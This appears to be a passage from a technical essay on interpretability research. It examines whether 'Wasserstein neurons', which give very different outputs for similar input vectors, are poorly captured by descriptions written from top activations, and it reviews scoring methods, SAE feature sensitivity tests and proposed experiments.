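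The "don't stop" neuron shows that the standard score can miss an error about text that looks very similar. It isn't necessarily a Wasserstein neuron, though, because the word before "stop" may have changed the input vector a lot.

Some tests also leave out borderline texts. Following *FADE*, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has a model rate how well each text matches a description, as 0, 1 or 2, and discards the texts rated 1. Many near neighbours are probably discarded this way. "The" would be kept, since it fits the description "determiners" perfectly, so such a test could catch the error in the example.

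### Differences among negative values

A neuron's highest activations can't show differences between its negative outputs. Neuron 5176, for instance, gives both tokens negative outputs in most of its top pairs, so a list of its highest activations might include neither token.

A high score doesn't rule this problem out. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 3 on 2 per cent of tokens, −0.5 on half of the rest and −3 on the other half. GELU turns these values into about 3, −0.15 and 0. A description that picks out the 2 per cent and treats all other tokens alike scores 0.985, because the gap between −0.15 and 0 adds little to the variance. The same description would score only 0.47 on the pre-activations.

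The score of 0.985 is correct, because most of the variation in what the neuron passes on comes from the positive values. But removing the negative values of Wasserstein neurons badly damaged grammar in two of the three models that Kong and colleagues tested. So a description could score very well and still leave out the part of a neuron's behaviour that the model's grammar depends on.

Yes-or-no tests make this worse, because they treat all inactive tokens as the same. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar problem with positive values. For each of 80 made-up features, it compared two descriptions that agreed on which inputs were active but disagreed on which were more active. The paper's own method, which takes strength into account, scored 42 percentage points higher than yes-or-no detection at choosing the correct description, after credit for ties.

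Reading a neuron's lowest pre-activations as well as its highest would solve part of the problem. For the determiner neuron, the lowest outputs would all be for "the", which would make the mistake obvious. Sampling from the whole range would also reveal any clusters in between.

### Differences that are hard to see in the text

A reader may not be able to see the difference between two inputs. For example, if a neuron produces very different outputs for two occurrences of "the", the reader has to work out which of the many differences between the sentences they appear in is responsible.

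One way to estimate how often this happens is to predict a neuron's output from the current word alone, using the neuron's average output for that word in other text. If the predictions are accurate, the neuron mostly separates different words, which a reader can see, and context matters less. Bills and colleagues compared descriptions with baselines of this kind, which helped them find less obvious neurons, such as ones that respond to similes.

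The Wasserstein neurons that Kong and colleagues describe may be relatively easy to interpret in this respect, because they are near the start of the model, where input vectors contain less information from context. But the evidence is mixed on whether descriptions get worse with depth. OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain, while Paulo and colleagues found lower scores for SAE features in the first few layers and roughly constant scores after that.

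### Sorting inputs into groups

Another approach is to sort the inputs into groups of similar vectors and describe the neuron's behaviour in each group. This can work well for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, because each thing may have its own group. But a neuron that separates close inputs can have both high and low outputs in the same group.

In the determiner example, all the determiners would probably go into one group. The neuron's average output for that group is (4 × 3 + 6 × (−2)) / 10 = 0, the same as for the other 90 per cent of the text. The neuron responds more strongly to determiners than to anything else, but someone comparing only the group averages would conclude that it does not respond to them.

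Real Wasserstein neurons don't seem to be this extreme. In the examples Sawmya and colleagues plotted, different clusters of inputs covered different parts of the neuron's output range, so grouping inputs by similarity captures some of what the neuron does. It may still miss finer distinctions between tokens in the same cluster.

### Tests of neuron descriptions

Stricter tests suggest that descriptions of neurons are often inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by checking whether each neuron activated on all the texts that fit its description, and only on those. The paper reports that even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and that changing the neurons' activations had little or none of the effect on the model's behaviour that the descriptions implied.

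Some scores may not measure the description at all. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of the same neurons. GPT-4's published predictions had a correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. The data files list each neuron's top-activating passages first, and a rule that ignored the description and predicted activity throughout the first five passages scored 0.227. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, which makes it look somewhat better than it should.

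Chen also shows how to split the correlation r into a part within passages and a part between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w measures how well the predictions follow differences between tokens in the same passage, and r_b measures how well they follow differences between passage averages. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If η² is 0.5, a prediction that gives every token its passage's true average scores 0.71, even though it doesn't distinguish between tokens within a passage.

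For Wasserstein neurons, r_w is probably the more useful number. The words "for" and "the" often occur in the same sentence, so knowing which sentences activate a neuron doesn't help much in predicting how it separates the two words.

Paulo and colleagues also found that descriptions of neurons scored well below descriptions of SAE features. Keeping only the most active neurons on each token narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

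All these results concern neurons in general, so they can't show whether Wasserstein neurons are harder to describe than others. They could even be easier, since the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are also strongly non-Gaussian and usually had clear interpretations. Polysemanticity could also lower a neuron's score whether or not the neuron separates close inputs, so a low score alone wouldn't identify its cause.

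### Tests on SAE features

There is more evidence about how SAE features respond to similar inputs than about how neurons do. An SAE feature is also a dot product with the input vector, followed by a cut-off, so it could in principle send similar inputs to dissimilar outputs in the same way. But researchers train SAEs separately from the language model, and that training causes some of the faults in SAE features.

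Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) tested how reliably features activate on text similar to their activating examples. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages and asked it to write ten new ones of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They didn't use a written description of the feature, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

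In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, only 82 (6 per cent) activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (2 per cent) on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, so the figures apply to fairly common features that don't need much context.

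Human annotators rated 79 per cent of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the new passages that did activate it.

This shows that a feature can have clear top examples and still not respond to similar text. Similar passages can have quite different vectors, so it doesn't show that the feature separates close input vectors. Absorption could also be the cause. This is when a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" activates instead. Absorption results from training SAEs to keep few features active, so there is no reason to expect it in neurons. Tian and colleagues suggest applying their test to neurons, with a cut-off for when a neuron counts as active, but leave this to future work.

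Sensitivity measures whether a feature misses text that it should respond to. In the determiner example, the description instead covers text that the neuron doesn't respond to. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this problem using random passages where the feature is inactive and up to 50 "harder negatives" per feature, where the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. For a neuron, researchers could use the inactive tokens whose input vectors are closest to those of its active tokens.

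Researchers would also need to repeat such tests with different examples, because scores can be very noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a feature in Pythia 160M that received nearly identical descriptions, all about algebraic equations, from five random draws of examples. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while its detection score was 0.650 every time. This feature was chosen to illustrate the problem, so most features probably vary less.

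### Describing what a neuron separates

The difficulty may come from interpreting neurons by their top examples, rather than from the neurons themselves. When Kong and colleagues instead read the pairs of tokens that each neuron separates most, they found coherent patterns for several Wasserstein neurons.

The same approach would work for the determiner neuron. "This" and "the" have close input vectors, but their outputs differ by 5, so pairs like these would be near the top of the list. A reader could then describe the neuron as giving "the" a low output and other determiners a high one, which is correct for every token in the example.

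Results from the older method also suggest that contrasts help. OpenAI reports that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to a description and then revised it after seeing how the neuron responded to them. These counterexamples may not have similar input vectors, though, so choosing them by vector distance might work better for Wasserstein neurons.

But the evidence from individual Wasserstein neurons is thin. Kong and colleagues describe only seven, which they present as interpretable examples, not a random sample. These seven could look the same even if no other Wasserstein neuron in the matrix had a readable pattern.

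The examples also don't show that the usual method fails, because Kong and colleagues don't report what someone would write after reading the same neurons' top activations. Neuron 1168 separates "and" from many other tokens. If "and" gets its highest outputs, the usual method would find the pattern just as easily. If "and" gets its lowest outputs, reading the lowest activations would be enough.

A contrast is also only a partial description, because it doesn't help predict the neuron's output for other kinds of token. Researchers could combine the two methods by describing the tokens at several output levels and then using close pairs to find the exceptions.

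Scoring these descriptions would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a model the description and two new tokens, each in context, whose input vectors are close, and ask which token gets the higher pre-activation. The descriptions would have to beat both random guessing, which would be right half the time, and descriptions written from top examples. Running the same test on ordinary neurons would show whether contrasts are especially useful for Wasserstein neurons or improve descriptions of any neuron.

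### How to measure the difficulty

Researchers could first use existing descriptions to test whether Wasserstein neurons are harder to describe. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 GPT-2 XL neurons, and anyone could calculate each neuron's WD by running text through the model. If Wasserstein neurons are harder to describe, their scores should be lower than those of other neurons in the same layer. The comparison is within layers because both WD and the quality of descriptions may change with depth.

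This comparison could easily miss the problem because the original test passages weren't chosen to include similar inputs. A better experiment would be to write new descriptions for Wasserstein neurons and for ordinary neurons from the same layer, then test each description twice, once on random inactive tokens and once on the inactive tokens whose input vectors are closest to those of active tokens. Accuracy would probably be lower on the closer tokens for both groups. If separating similar inputs makes a neuron harder to describe, accuracy should fall further for the Wasserstein neurons.

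Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. EleutherAI, the research group behind the open-source pipeline, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. An experiment on a few thousand neurons would involve far fewer descriptions, though each would need several rounds of testing to average out noise.
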